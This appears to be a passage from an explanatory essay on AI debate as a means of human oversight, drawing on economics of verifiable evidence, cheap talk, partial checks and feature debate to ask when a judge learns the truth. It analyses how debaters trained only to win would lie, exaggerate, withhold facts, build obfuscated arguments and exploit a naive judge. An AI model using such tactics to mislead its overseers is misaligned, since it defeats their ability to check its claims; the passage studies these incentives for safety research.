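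The judge has time for two messages. She does far better to let Alice name a figure and then let Bob reply than to take both messages from Bob, even though Alice has no evidence and an obvious motive to exaggerate. The judge awards Alice's figure unless Bob can rule it out, in which case she awards 1. If Bob sends both messages, his two documents rule out only two figures, and Lipman shows that in any such equilibrium the judge fails to distinguish at least 998 of the possible figures.

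Suppose the damage is 640. If Alice claims 640, Bob has no document against it, and she receives 640. If she claims 700, he refutes the claim and she receives 1. Claiming 600 wouldn't help her either, because Bob would refute that too. The judge therefore learns the exact figure even though Alice has no evidence and Bob ends up showing none. Lipman points out that the judge is better off with one message from each party than with 500 from Bob, which would still leave hundreds of figures open.

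In the general version, any number of debaters know the true state and have the same evidence. Each gets at least one turn, in which he names a state and shows a piece of evidence. The judge provisionally accepts the first claim that has adequate support. If a later speaker shows evidence that rules out that claim and adequately supports his own, she accepts the new claim instead. Her conclusion is the claim she holds at the end. Lipman calls this rule "believe unless refuted".

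Claims need support because some false claims are impossible to refute. In the bridge example, suppose that no document could ever prove the absence of a crack. Then every message available when there is no crack (state s) would also be available when there is one (state t), so M(s) is strictly contained in M(t), and nobody could refute a false claim of a crack. The judge should therefore presume that there is no crack until someone shows her page 212. In general, the burden of proof for a state s is the set B(s) of messages in M(s) that are not available in any state whose own message set is a strict subset of M(s).

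Let s be the true state and s′ any other state. Refutability requires the burden of proof B(s) to include at least one message that is not in M(s′), unless M(s) is strictly contained in M(s′). A debater who sends that message both rules out s′ and supports s.

The theorem also requires conflicting preferences. For any two conclusions the judge might reach, one debater must prefer the first and another the second. Two debaters who defend opposite answers in a zero-sum game meet this condition, and the judge doesn't need to know who prefers which conclusion. If refutability holds as well, she reaches the truth in every equilibrium.

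To see why, suppose the debate ended with the judge believing s′ when the truth was s. Some debater would have preferred s, and he had a turn. If a false claim was standing then, its author had supported it with genuine evidence, which was available in s. That evidence ruled out every state whose messages were all also available under the false claim. It did not rule out s, so s had at least one message that was unavailable under the false claim. By refutability, the dissatisfied debater could have ruled out the false claim and supported s in one move. Nobody could have refuted s afterwards, because it was true. The debater therefore passed up a gain, so the debate was not in equilibrium.

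The earlier argument about opposed parties with hard evidence had the same structure, but it needed a party who could prove the truth outright. Here, that party needs only enough evidence to refute the current false claim. Suppose the state consists of ten yes-or-no facts and a speaker may demonstrate any one of them in a turn. Demonstrating one fact leaves 512 of the 1,024 possible combinations open. Refutability still holds, because any false list gets at least one fact wrong, and an opponent can demonstrate that fact.

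The photograph game is almost the same problem, with pixels in place of the ten facts. Alice could describe the entire picture, and Bob could reveal a pixel where her description was wrong. But in Lipman and Seppi's model, a speaker can freely name one state out of any number in a single message. A complete description of a photograph might run to millions of pixels, which no judge could take in. Recursive argument avoids this because Alice states only the parts of her case that Bob disputes.

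Lipman considers refutability a fairly weak assumption, but it fails in some ordinary situations. Suppose Bob owes two instalments, has paid both and holds a receipt for each, but has time to show only one. To support his claim to have paid both, he needs a single message that rules out both that he paid only the first and that he paid only the second, and neither receipt does that. The condition would hold if he could show both receipts together.

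It fails completely when every message can be sent whether or not it is true, because then no message rules anything out. Lipman and Seppi's result therefore only partly supports the debate theorists. Unsupported claims can make a small amount of proof much more useful, but some proof is still necessary.

### What the equivalence needs

An unchecked claim can be as strong as documentary evidence only if a refutation exists whenever the claim is false. In mathematics one always exists, because a false result requires a false step somewhere, but for a false claim about the world there may be none. If the inspectors never looked at a girder, Alice can say that it is sound and Bob will have no page to cite against her. The refutation must also be genuine. Lipman notes that if forgery is possible, a house deed proves only that the person has owned a home or that someone has committed forgery.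 If debaters could fake pixels, revealing one would prove very little, and Bob's failure to reveal one would no longer count as an admission.

To refute Alice, Bob must also be able to choose the half that contains the error at every split, so knowing that seven is the wrong total is not enough. If he had chosen at random in the game up to 16, he would have reached the number 9 one time in 16, and with 300 splits he would have practically no chance. Alice may even construct an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find. The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 gives an honest Bob a computationally feasible strategy that wins with overwhelming probability, whatever Alice does, but only for problems that divide into subclaims in a sufficiently stable way.

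Finally, the judge has to interpret the refutation correctly. Irving and colleagues want a debater to lose over one exposed flaw, even if nobody answered the debater's other points, whereas competitive debating penalises speakers for leaving arguments unanswered. They worry that a judge might side with Alice because of one emotionally convincing point, even after Bob has shown that another of her points was misleading. For arguments that combine several weak pieces of evidence, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack only the points they overstate. The judge also has to be right about the leaf step, which is harder if the debate ends on whether an inspector was careless.

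## Debate claims as free assertions with a limited check

In every argument for recursive debate so far, the judge can check something, such as a number, a pixel or a document. On a more sceptical view, that check is her only source of information about which debater is right. The argument for this view starts with a debate in which she can check nothing.

### A debate about a hidden coin

A short proof supports Irving and colleagues' warning about debating a coin that nobody uncovers, and the proof applies to much more than coins.

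Suppose Alice and Bob have seen a fair coin land and the judge has not. Alice has to argue for heads and Bob for tails, and each cares only about winning. The judge must decide, so she goes by whether each debater is calm or indignant. The table gives the chance that she sides with Alice in each case.

| | Bob is calm | Bob is indignant |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is calm | 80% | 40% |
| Alice is indignant | 50% | 70% |

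If Alice is calm one time in three, at random, she wins 60 per cent of the time whatever Bob does. Bob can hold her to 60 per cent, whatever she does, by being calm half the time. So Alice wins 60 per cent of well-played debates, regardless of how the coin landed. The judge is therefore right 60 per cent of the time when it landed heads and 40 per cent when it landed tails, which averages to half, no better than guessing without hearing the debate.

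The same reasoning applies to any judging rule. A rule assigns each possible transcript a probability that Alice wins. If the debaters can produce every transcript in every state and care only about winning, they have the same options and payoffs, and so play the same zero-sum game, in every state. If the game is finite, it has a value v, meaning that Alice has a strategy that wins with probability at least v whatever Bob does, and Bob has a strategy that holds her to at most v. If both play these strategies, Alice wins with probability v whether her answer is true or false.

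A longer debate or a more careful judge may change v, but v will still be the same in every state. If Alice's answer is true with probability q, the judge is right with probability qv + (1 − q)(1 − v). This is never higher than if the judge always chose the more likely answer.

Debaters who choose their own answers might give a true one even when they expect a false one to do equally well. But the judging rule doesn't favour the true answer, so training that rewards wins wouldn't teach them to choose it.

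*Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) covers the one-speaker version, where a buyer can only accept or reject and the seller always wants her to accept. His messages then give her no more information than the certificates that any seller could print.

The result covers only facts that the judge cannot test. If she knows how passports work or can follow a proof, a false statement may fail where a true one would succeed, which gives the debate a check.

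### Experts who want more than a win

Economists know of many situations in which free assertions inform a decision maker. Most involve experts whose preferences depend on the truth.

In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) study a decision maker who wants to choose a number equal to the true state, which lies between 0 and 1. Two experts know the state, and each wants her to choose a number that differs from it by a fixed bias. In one example, an expert wants a number 0.025 above the state, and two neighbouring messages would lead her to choose about 0.064 or 0.231. If the state is about 0.122, he wants 0.147, which is halfway between the two numbers, so he doesn't mind which she chooses. He prefers the lower number if the state is below 0.122 and the higher number if it is above. He therefore has a reason to distinguish low states from high ones despite his bias.

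If two experts are biased in the same direction, consulting both reveals no more than consulting the less biased one alone. If their biases are opposed, consulting both helps, and the experts reveal the state exactly over part of its range, though never over all of it. If both are what Krishna and Morgan call extremists, the decision maker learns nothing from them, separately or together. A debater trained only to win is more extreme still, because it is rewarded for the same verdict whatever the truth is.

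Experts can reveal more when the decision has several parts. Suppose a council is setting budgets for roads and schools. One adviser wants more spent on roads than the council does but shares its view of schools. Another is biased about schools but shares its view of roads. The council can learn what it needs about both budgets by asking each adviser about the one on which that adviser agrees with it. Ball and Gao credit Battaglini (2002) with the underlying idea that an expert can credibly reveal information along a dimension where the expert's interests match the decision maker's. Zero-sum debaters share no such interest with the judge, because they care about the judge's beliefs only for their effect on the verdict.

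Sanesi and Vaccari describe a simpler equilibrium for yes-or-no decisions, in which two advocates each recommend the option they prefer. In the bridge example, suppose the safety margin is a score from −10 to 10, with every score equally likely, and the judge should reopen the bridge if the score is positive. A haulage firm wants it open at any score above −3, and a residents' group only at scores above 2. Both recommend closure below −3 and reopening above 2. When they disagree, the average score is −0.5, so the judge keeps the bridge closed. She is wrong only when the score is between 0 and 2, which is 10 per cent of the time. If she consulted only the firm, she would follow its advice and be wrong 15 per cent of the time.

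Now suppose the firm wants the bridge open and the residents want it closed, whatever the score. They always disagree, so the judge learns nothing and is wrong half the time. Debaters assigned to opposite answers and rewarded only for winning are in the same position. Even with the milder advocates, informative advice is only one possible outcome. The judge might instead ignore both of them, and then neither has a reason to say anything meaningful.

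### Costs of lying

If a debater were penalized for lying, the game would depend on the true state. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a speaker who wants to seem better than he is and faces a larger penalty for bigger exaggerations. With no penalty, his claims are free assertions, and as the penalty rises without limit, he comes close to telling the truth. In between, nearly everyone exaggerates and the listener discounts what she hears, so she would underrate a speaker who told the truth. The best speakers run out of room to exaggerate, so several of them send the same top messages, and the listener cannot fully tell them apart however large the penalty is.

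Lying costs also strengthen competition. Under free assertion, a judge can ignore a second source without missing anything, since a source she ignores loses nothing by talking nonsense. Sanesi and Vaccari point out that this no longer holds when lying is costly. A source that cannot affect the decision will then tell the truth to avoid the cost, which gives the judge a reason to listen to it.

It is less clear why an AI debater would bear a cost for lying. Kartik mentions penalties after a random audit, the effort of falsifying records, and a dislike of lying as possible sources. A language model can falsify a record with little effort. Other training may have given it some reluctance to lie, but rewarding it for winning debates would tend to weaken that reluctance wherever lies win. Audits are more promising because the people who run the debate can impose them, but they require a judge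 who can check at least part of what the debaters claim.

### One check on two claims

In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) ask how much a listener can learn from a single check when the speaker may say anything. In one example, a worker has held two jobs and performed well or badly in each. An employer wants to hire him only if he performed well in both, but she has time to interview only one of his former employers.

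Three kinds of worker matter here: one who was good in both jobs, one who was good only in the first and one who was good only in the second. All three can claim to have been good in both. Suppose that, on hearing this claim, the employer rejects the worker with probability r, checks the first job with probability a and checks the second with probability b, where r + a + b = 1. She hires him if the check confirms what he said. She wrongly rejects the worker who was good in both jobs with probability r, wrongly hires the one good only in the first with probability a, and wrongly hires the one good only in the second with probability b. These three probabilities add up to 1. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule can bring the total below 1, and call this the L-principle. If the three kinds of worker are equally common and there are no others, she will be wrong at least a third of the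 time.

A one-third chance of a mistake is also the worst the listener can face with two aspects and one check, if she chooses her rule well. Suppose the speaker deserves acceptance with probability d. If she rejects everyone, she makes a mistake with probability d. If she checks one of his two claims at random and accepts him if it is true, she makes a mistake with probability at most (1 − d)/2. Whatever d is, at least one of these probabilities is no more than a third.

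The speaker's claims can still make the listener's decisions a good deal more accurate. Suppose performance in each job is a score between 0 and 1, with all combinations equally likely, and the employer wants workers whose scores add up to at least 1. If she ignores the worker and always checks the first job, her best rule is to hire him if that score is at least 1/2, which is wrong a quarter of the time. If she instead lets him say which job to check and hires him if the score is at least 2/3, she is wrong only a sixth of the time. She still makes mistakes, such as turning away a worker with two scores of 0.6 and hiring one with scores of 0.7 and 0.1, but Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better.

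Sometimes the check would be useless without the speaker's claim. A lawyer argues that a judge should release his client because two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to question only one of them. Suppose each testimony gives one of ten possible times, and all hundred combinations are equally likely. The judge can't learn whether the witnesses agree just by hearing one of them. But if the lawyer must first say what both witnesses said, she can question one at random and release the client if the lawyer reported that testimony correctly. The lawyer can succeed by telling the truth when the witnesses contradict each other. If they agree, he has to misreport at least one testimony, and she catches him at least half the time. Her overall error rate is 5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if she released everyone and 9 per cent under the best rule that does not choose the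 witness at random.

This supports part of the case for recursive argument. The lawyer's claim is a free assertion, but it turns a fact that was uninformative by itself into a test. A lie still succeeds half the time, so his two statements are not both as good as documents.

A check guided by an informed opponent can do much better than a random one. Suppose a rival who wants the worker rejected knows how the worker performed in both jobs, and the employer checks whichever job the rival names. The rival will name a bad job if there is one, and can do no damage if both were good. The employer still makes only one check, but she now makes no mistakes about any of the three kinds of worker, whereas previously her mistakes totaled 1. This improvement depends entirely on the rival knowing how the worker performed.

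### Learning everything from one check

A single check is unusually weak when the decision is yes or no. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, show that one check can sometimes be enough for a listener to learn everything the speaker knows when the speaker's reward varies by degree. Suppose a software firm wants to know a job candidate's skill at mathematics, x, and at coding, y. The candidate wants the firm's estimate of x + y to be as high as possible, and the firm has time for only one test.

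The firm asks him what share of his total skill is mathematical, p = x/(x + y), then tests his mathematics with probability p and his coding with probability 1 − p. Suppose his mathematical skill x is 0.6 and his coding skill y is 0.2, so the honest report is 0.75. If the firm tests his mathematics, it finds 0.6, which should be three quarters of his total, so it infers that his coding is 0.2. If it tests his coding, it finds 0.2 and infers that his mathematics is 0.6. Either way, it estimates his total skill as 0.8.

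If he reports 0.5 instead, the firm tests each skill half the time and assumes that the other is equal to it. It credits him with 1.2 after a mathematics test and 0.4 after a coding test, which average 0.8. If he reports 0.9, he gets about 0.67 nine times in ten and 2.0 one time in ten, which also average 0.8. No report does better than the truth on average, but these false reports do equally well. The firm can make lying strictly worse by asking for both scores and giving him no credit if the tested score is lower than he claimed. If he claims 0.6 for mathematics and 0.5 for coding, and the firm tests his mathematics with probability 0.6/1.1, he gets credit of 1.1 after a mathematics test and nothing after a coding test. His average is 0.6, compared with 0.8 for honesty.

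Whether the method works depends on how the candidate's reward combines the two skills. Let V(x, y) be what the candidate gains if the firm believes his skills are x and y, with V(0, 0) = 0. The firm can learn everything if and only if V(x, y) is never greater than V(x, 0) + V(0, y). In other words, seeming good at both skills must be worth no more than the combined value of seeming good at each alone. This holds whenever V is submodular, which means that an improvement in one skill is worth no more when the other is already high. A sum of the two skills satisfies the condition, and so does a reward that depends only on the better skill.

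A single test is not enough if the reward depends on the weaker skill. A candidate with 1 in mathematics and 0 in coding then earns nothing by being honest, and neither does one with 0 in mathematics and 1 in coding, so both would like to claim 1 in each. To stop the first, the firm must always test coding, and to stop the second, it must always test mathematics, but it can run only one test.

Debates often have this unfavourable form. If Alice needs two subclaims to be true and wins only if the judge believes both, being right about only one earns her nothing. A graded reward would give her something to lose by lying, even when her case is weak. Suppose she earned half a point for each subclaim the judge came to believe, and nothing if the judge caught her in a lie. If only one subclaim is true, she can say so and earn half a point. If she claims both and the judge checks one at random,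 she earns a full point half the time and nothing otherwise, so on average she gains nothing by lying.

### Steering the check

Ball and Gao return to the buyer who can only accept or reject, and let her inspect one of a product's N attributes after hearing from the seller. His message alone cannot change her decision, but it can change which attribute she inspects. In what Ball and Gao call a top-k equilibrium, he names the k best attributes without saying how good they are. She inspects one of those at random and buys the product if that attribute is good.

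In their numerical example, a product has four attributes, and the number of good ones is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. Each good attribute is worth 1 to the buyer. At a price of 1.5, the outcomes are as follows:

| What the seller names | Chance of a sale | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0.75 |
| The best attribute | 80% | 0.80 |
| The best two | 70% | 0.85 |
| The best three | 60% | 0.83 |
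| (Buyer knows everything) | 60% | 0.90 |

The seller prefers to name one attribute, because then any product with at least one good attribute sells. The buyer also gains from his advice, though she would rather he named two. At a slightly higher price of 1.67, she does no better when he names the best attribute than when she inspects one at random, so the seller gets all the benefit of communication. A debater who directs a judge to the strongest page in a report may be just as selective, even if everything on the page is true.

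Ball and Gao's equilibria do not require the buyer to commit to a checking rule. Glazer and Rubinstein assume commitment when they look for the best rule, but then prove that the listener can do equally well without it. In the equilibrium they construct, the speaker mixes truth and lies so that the listener is willing to follow the rule without being bound to it. Without commitment, though, the same game has other equilibria in which the listener makes more mistakes. Carroll and Egorov also start from commitment, but their method doesn't need it if the listener has to run one test. After hearing the candidate's report, the listener expects to reach the same conclusion whichever skill she tests, so she has no reason to depart from the planned probabilities of testing each skill.

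Commitment matters more for whether she checks at all. If a candidate states both scores and the firm expects him to be honest, even a small cost will make it skip the test. But if firms skip the test, candidates have no reason to be honest. Carroll and Egorov note that asking only for the share p avoids this, because the firm still needs a test to learn how skilled he is. In AI training, the designers can fix the chance of a check in advance and have software carry it out, whereas a human judge who already finds Alice convincing may not bother to check.

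### What people do with one check

*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) tested Glazer and Rubinstein's theory on 192 students at the University of Nottingham. In each of 30 rounds, a sender saw a hand of two cards, each numbered from 1 to 9. The hand was good if the numbers added up to at least 11. The sender made a claim about both cards, and the receiver saw one of them before accepting or rejecting the hand. The receiver earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one, while the sender earned a point whenever the receiver accepted. The receiver chose which card to see in one version of the game, and the sender chose in the other.

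In theory, the receiver does best by accepting exactly those hands that contain a 7 or higher. This is wrong for 15 of the 81 possible hands, so she would be right about 81 per cent of the time against a sender who exploits every opportunity.

When receivers chose which card to check, senders described 92 per cent of good hands truthfully but only 19 per cent of bad ones. Senders whose bad hand included one high card usually told the truth about that card and exaggerated the low one. The receiver's best response is generally to check the card with the higher claimed value, but receivers did so only 65 per cent of the time. When the card contradicted the claim, they rejected the hand 95 per cent of the time.

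Receivers made the right decision in 78.2 per cent of rounds when they chose the card and in 76.7 per cent when the sender did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Burdea and colleagues also worked out how various rules would have performed against the claims that senders made when receivers chose the card:

| Receiver's rule | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Reject every hand | 56.2% |
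| Check a card at random; accept if the sender claims a good hand and the card matches | 79.2% |
| Check the higher claim; accept if the card is 7 or more | 81.7% |
| The same, but only if the sender claims a good hand and the card matches | 84.8% |
| Choose the best response to each possible pair of claims | 85.3% |

One check helped receivers a great deal, and they got most of the benefit without any training. They could have gained a few more points by following a simple rule. Part of that gain came from senders who admitted to a bad hand even though they would earn nothing by it. Only one of the 198 hands that senders described as bad was good. A system trained hard to win would probably make fewer such admissions, so 81 per cent is a better guide than 85. The experiment also had no opponent. A second player who knew both cards and wanted a rejection could have told the receiver which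 one to turn over.

### Deterring a lie

In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, checks catch some liars but do not deter them. An applicant who deserves rejection will be rejected if he tells the truth, so he may as well lie and hope the listener checks the other claim.

Let p be the chance that a check exposes a lie. Let G be what the liar gains, compared with honesty, if nobody notices, and L what he loses, compared with honesty, if somebody does. The check deters him if

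pL ≥ (1 − p)G.

If a debater would lose as much from an exposed lie as he would gain from a successful one, the probability of exposure, p, must be at least one half to deter him. If he would lose nine times as much, a 10 per cent chance of exposure is enough. Tax authorities can audit few returns and still discourage fraud because a fine can be much larger than the tax a person tried to avoid.

A debate that ends only in a win or a loss has no such fines, so a liar can do no worse than lose. Suppose Alice would win with probability w by being honest, always wins with an unnoticed lie and always loses with an exposed one. Then her gain from an unnoticed lie, G, is 1 − w, her loss from an exposed one, L, is w, and the condition for deterring her becomes p ≥ 1 − w, where p is the chance of exposure. If she is defending a true answer and would win honestly 90 per cent of the time, a 10 per cent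 chance of exposure deters her. If the rules have assigned her a false answer and honesty means conceding, w is zero, so she loses nothing by lying and no value of p below 1 will deter her.

Designers could add a penalty on top of the loss. If being caught set Alice back by nine wins, a 10 per cent chance of it would deter her even when she was defending a false answer. But checks sometimes go wrong, so a heavy penalty would also discourage honest debaters from making true claims that a judge might misread.

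Repeating the check may make Alice's lies fail even if she is still willing to lie. If each check has an independent 20 per cent chance of exposing her, she survives ten checks about 11 per cent of the time and twenty checks about 1 per cent of the time. The checks must be independent, because checking the same accurate page ten times exposes nothing.

The other remedy is to let debaters choose their answers, as Irving and colleagues do. Suppose Bob gives the true answer. If Alice gives it too, each should win about half the time, so she no longer has to choose between lying and certain defeat. If she gives a false answer, she wins only if it escapes exposure, with probability 1 − p, and the judge then prefers it to Bob's, with probability r. Lying gains her nothing if (1 − p)r is at most one half. When the judge finds both answers equally plausible, r is one half and any chance of exposure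 is enough. If the false answer would win three quarters of the time when unexposed, p must be at least one third, and if it would always win, p must be at least one half.

These thresholds are harder to meet than they look, because a recursive debate exposes a lie only if Bob recognises the false step, has time to reach it and gets a correct ruling on it. If these three events are independent and each has a probability of 0.8, p is about 0.51, which is barely enough to deter a false answer that would otherwise always win.

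## How much can a short debate show?

A debate may end before the judge has seen enough, even when every fact in it is genuine and both debaters know all of them. A fact can stay hidden because a debater chooses to withhold it, or because a debater who wants to show it has no turns left. The economists' remedies address withholding. In unraveling, the judge holds silence against a party who could have spoken, and a rival can also reveal what that party hides. Neither remedy works when there are more relevant facts than turns.

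### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey studied this limit in feature debate, their model in which debaters can only state true values of the world's features. The question asks for a number from 0 to 1 that depends on some of those features. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes and 0 means no. Each debater gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. The judge starts with accurate odds for every possible world, updates them by Bayes' rule as the debaters reveal features, and ends with an estimate of the answer. Each debater wants that estimate to be close to her own answer and far from her opponent's.

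If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate finds the truth, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. With N + 1 relevant features, this is no longer guaranteed, and the judge's error can be as high as 1, which means she is sure of the opposite of the truth. For some questions her average error is one half, which she could match without a debate by always answering one half.

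### Facts that count only together

A short debate can be unfair to the honest side when the claim is a conjunction, which holds only if every part of it does. Suppose a bridge has ten girders, each independently sound with probability one half, and the debate is about whether all ten are sound. In fact they are. Each debater may show the judge four inspection pages. Alice, who is arguing for yes, shows pages for four sound girders, and Bob shows four pages about the paint. The judge's probability that all ten are sound rises from 1 in 1,024 to only 1 in 64, so she sides with Bob. Alice would need ten pages to prove her answer, but Bob can win by showing pages that are irrelevant to it.

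In one version, each feature can take any value from 0 to 1, and the question is whether N + 1 of them all equal 1. The judge gives that a probability of zero and doesn't revise it until she has seen the last of those features, so the error reaches exactly 1.

Alice had no time to show the other six girders, but Bob chose not to show them. A shrewder judge would notice that Bob had four turns and needed only one cracked girder to win, and would conclude that there wasn't one. Kovařík and Carey's judge instead updates on the values she sees and ignores why the debaters chose them. Their result on conjunctions therefore depends partly on a naive judge, though such a judge may be realistic, given how poorly the receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment interpreted silence.

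Exclusive-or questions are harder to settle in a short debate. Suppose a lamp is wired to ten switches so that it is on when an odd number of them are up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, a judge who has seen nine of them still gives the lamp a 50 per cent chance of being on. Unless one debater can reveal all ten alone, the best answer for both is one half, which is always off by one half because the correct answer is 0 or 1. A debater's failure to reveal a switch tells the judge little, because no single switch favours either side. The judge could order each debater to reveal half of the switches and rule that anyone who refuses loses. This works only for up to 2N switches, where N is the number each debater can reveal, because the two debaters can't show her more than that between them.

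If the judge expects most switches to be down, her estimate swings as she is shown each one. Suppose she gives each switch a 1 per cent chance of being up, but all ten are up. She first gives the lamp a 9 per cent chance of being on, then 92 per cent after the first switch and 7 per cent after the second. She is confident every time, and whoever speaks last wins. Kovařík and Carey conclude that if reversing the order of speaking changes the outcome a great deal, the debate is probably far from the truth. In their model, the worst-case error is at least half the gap between the estimates from the two orders.

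Debaters can also use true facts to waste time. Suppose Bob shows a page recording that a bearing failed its first test, but withholds the records showing that the engineers replaced it. The page seems to refute Alice's case, and she needs three documents, and so three turns, to prove the bearing was replaced. If each debater has twelve turns and Alice's main case needs ten, answering Bob leaves her one turn short, even though both debaters have shown only genuine documents.

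### When a few facts are enough

Short debates do better when each fact bears on the answer separately, as the answers to a survey might. Kovařík and Carey model this as independent evidence. The strength of a fact is the logarithm of a ratio: how likely the fact is if the answer is yes, divided by how likely it is if the answer is no. With logarithms to base 2, a fact of strength 1 doubles the odds of yes, and a fact of strength −1 halves them. Strengths simply add up, so each debater shows the N strongest facts on her side, and the judge ends with

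final log-odds = prior log-odds + (N strongest facts for yes) − (N strongest facts for no),

where the strengths in the last bracket count as positive numbers.

For example, suppose the judge starts at even odds and each point of strength doubles the odds for one side. Alice has facts of strength 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 for yes, and Bob has facts of strength 2, 2, 1 and 1 for no. All the evidence together gives 8 − 6 = 2, which is odds of four to one for yes, or a probability of 80 per cent. If each debater has two turns and presents their strongest facts, the judge reaches only 5 − 4 = 1, or 67 per cent. The order of speaking makes no difference, and the debaters' best answer is the estimate they know the judge will reach.

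The accuracy of a short debate depends on the balance of the evidence that nobody has had time to show. In a short debate, a strong case made of many small facts loses to a weaker one made of a few large facts. If Alice instead had forty facts of strength 0.1 and Bob had two of strength 1, the correct probability would still be 80 per cent, but the judge would put it at 22 per cent after two turns each and at only 50 per cent after twenty.

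The judge can at least see when further debate would be pointless, provided that debaters show their strongest facts first. If Bob's latest fact had strength 0.1 and he has three turns left, he can move the log-odds by at most 0.3. Short debates also work when later details matter less and less. In one version, each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature, and feature number i accounts for at most 1/2^i of the possible variation in the answer. Kovařík and Carey prove that after N turns each, the error is at most 1/2^√N of that variation, with the square root rounded down. This bound is 1/8 after nine turns each and 1/32 after twenty-five.

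*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) also describes the bias against small, common facts and gives a way to remove it. Two advocates each hold a large pool of genuine measurements. A fifth of the measurements are 9 and the rest are 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants the receiver's estimate to be high and the other wants it to be low. The receiver naively averages whatever she sees. If each advocate chooses half of the measurements she sees, one shows only 9s and the other only 4s, so she estimates 6.5.

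Cao and Sun's remedy is to assign every measurement its own slot before anyone knows its value. If the owner withholds it, the slot stays empty. With 100 slots each, one advocate shows twenty 9s and the other shows eighty 4s, which together average 5. Both still withhold everything that would hurt them, but this does no harm because they cannot fill the empty slots with other measurements. In a debate, someone with twelve turns can leave out the facts that hurt her and use every turn for one of her twelve best.

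*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) used an experiment with 414 students to separate the effect of withholding evidence from the effect of having limited space to show it. A sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow and drew some lettered balls from it. Balls marked A made up 45 per cent of the balls in a red urn and 10 per cent in a yellow one. The sender could show the receiver at most one ball in some sessions and at most three in others, and earned more when the receiver thought the urn was more likely to be red. The receiver knew how many balls the sender had drawn. The table gives the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess, where 1 would mean perfect communication.

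| Balls drawn | One shown: theory | One shown: observed | Three shown: theory | Three shown: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many as the sender could show | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

When senders could show every ball they had drawn, they filled only about two thirds of their slots. With 10 or 50 balls, they filled at least 95 per cent, because they could nearly always find good balls to show. Forcing them to fill every slot would therefore have achieved very little in those cases, where the problem was worst.

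Giving the sender more evidence did not always make communication worse. In theory, a sender who must show three balls communicates better with ten to choose from than with three, since someone with a yellow urn will often fail to find three A's among ten. With fifty balls, even a yellow urn almost always yields an A, so seeing a single A should leave the receiver thinking a red urn is about 50 per cent likely. Receivers put the chance at 64 per cent, which was too high, though lower than the 82 per cent they guessed when the sender had drawn only one ball. A minority of senders also refused to show misleading balls, which helps to explain why communication beat the theory's very low prediction of 0.06. A debater trained to win would be less likely to refuse. Unlike a debate, the experiment also had no opposing sender.

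### Which counterarguments should count

A judge who has time for only a few facts can learn something from the debaters' choice of facts. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, asked 38 students in Tel Aviv to imagine a public debate about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent had just proved that it got worse in Bangkok. The student could prove that it got better in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels, but had time for only one. Half the students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21 per cent. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78 per cent of another group chose Brussels.

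Glazer and Rubinstein argue that preferring Manila to Cairo as a reply to Bangkok may be sensible, though it looks like a fallacy because Manila is no better as evidence about the world's capitals. A debater who answers with Cairo seems to admit that Manila would not have helped him.

Their model has five aspects of equal weight, each of which favours one debater or the other. The right decision goes to whichever debater has at least three. There are 32 possible combinations, and the judge can hear only two facts. If Alice alone speaks and wins by showing any two aspects in her favour, the judge is wrong in the ten combinations where Alice has exactly two. If the two must both come from aspects 1 to 3, or else be 4 and 5, the judge is wrong in only four. When both debaters show one fact at the same time, the best rule makes the equivalent of five mistakes. The best rule of all lets Bob reply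 to Alice, and makes three:

| Alice shows | Bob wins only if he replies with |
|---|---|
| Aspect 1 | Aspect 2 |
| Aspect 2 | Aspect 3 or 5 |
| Aspect 3 | Aspect 4 |
| Aspect 4 | Aspect 2 or 5 |
| Aspect 5 | Aspect 1 or 4 |

Under this rule, neither aspect 1 nor aspect 3 defeats the other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every best rule contains such a pair, so a good judge cannot rank facts by strength alone. The rule works because it lets the judge recognize when Bob's silence isn't due to lack of time. Bob has only one turn, so the judge could ordinarily infer nothing from his silence about most of the aspects. But Bob knows from the rule which facts would win, and he has time to show any one of them. If he shows something else, the judge can infer that he has none of them.

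People might struggle to apply such a rule. In the capitals example, Glazer and Rubinstein consider rules for replies that mention only whether a city is in the Far East, and the best of these rules makes seven mistakes.

All the mistakes disappear if Alice may make a claim without proving it. She names three aspects that she says favour her, and Bob wins only if he shows that one of them favours him. He can do this exactly when her claim is false, which it must be if fewer than three aspects favour her. The judge sees at most one proven fact, which is less evidence than under any of the other rules. In an example this small, mistakes can also be avoided without unproved claims. Glazer and Rubinstein also found an error-free rule in which debaters show only true facts but may show ones that hurt their own side. That rule is more complicated, and the judge still has to see two facts.

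### One challenge in place of 1,000 facts

Suppose Alice claims that all 1,000 bolts on the bridge are tight. If she could only reveal facts, she would need 1,000 inspection records. But if she can make the claim and Bob has to name a loose bolt, the judge only has to check that bolt to settle the debate. Bob's silence is also much easier to interpret than in feature debate, because he needs only one turn to name a bolt and so can't have run out of time. Kovařík and Carey think that general claims like this, which an opponent can later falsify, are critical to the success of debate.

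A debate about a lamp with 1,000 switches takes a little longer, because no single switch is enough to refute a claim that the lamp is on. Alice says whether each half of the list has an odd or even number of switches up, and the two debaters then narrow the dispute as they did when counting primes. After ten challenges, only one switch is still in dispute, and the judge checks it.

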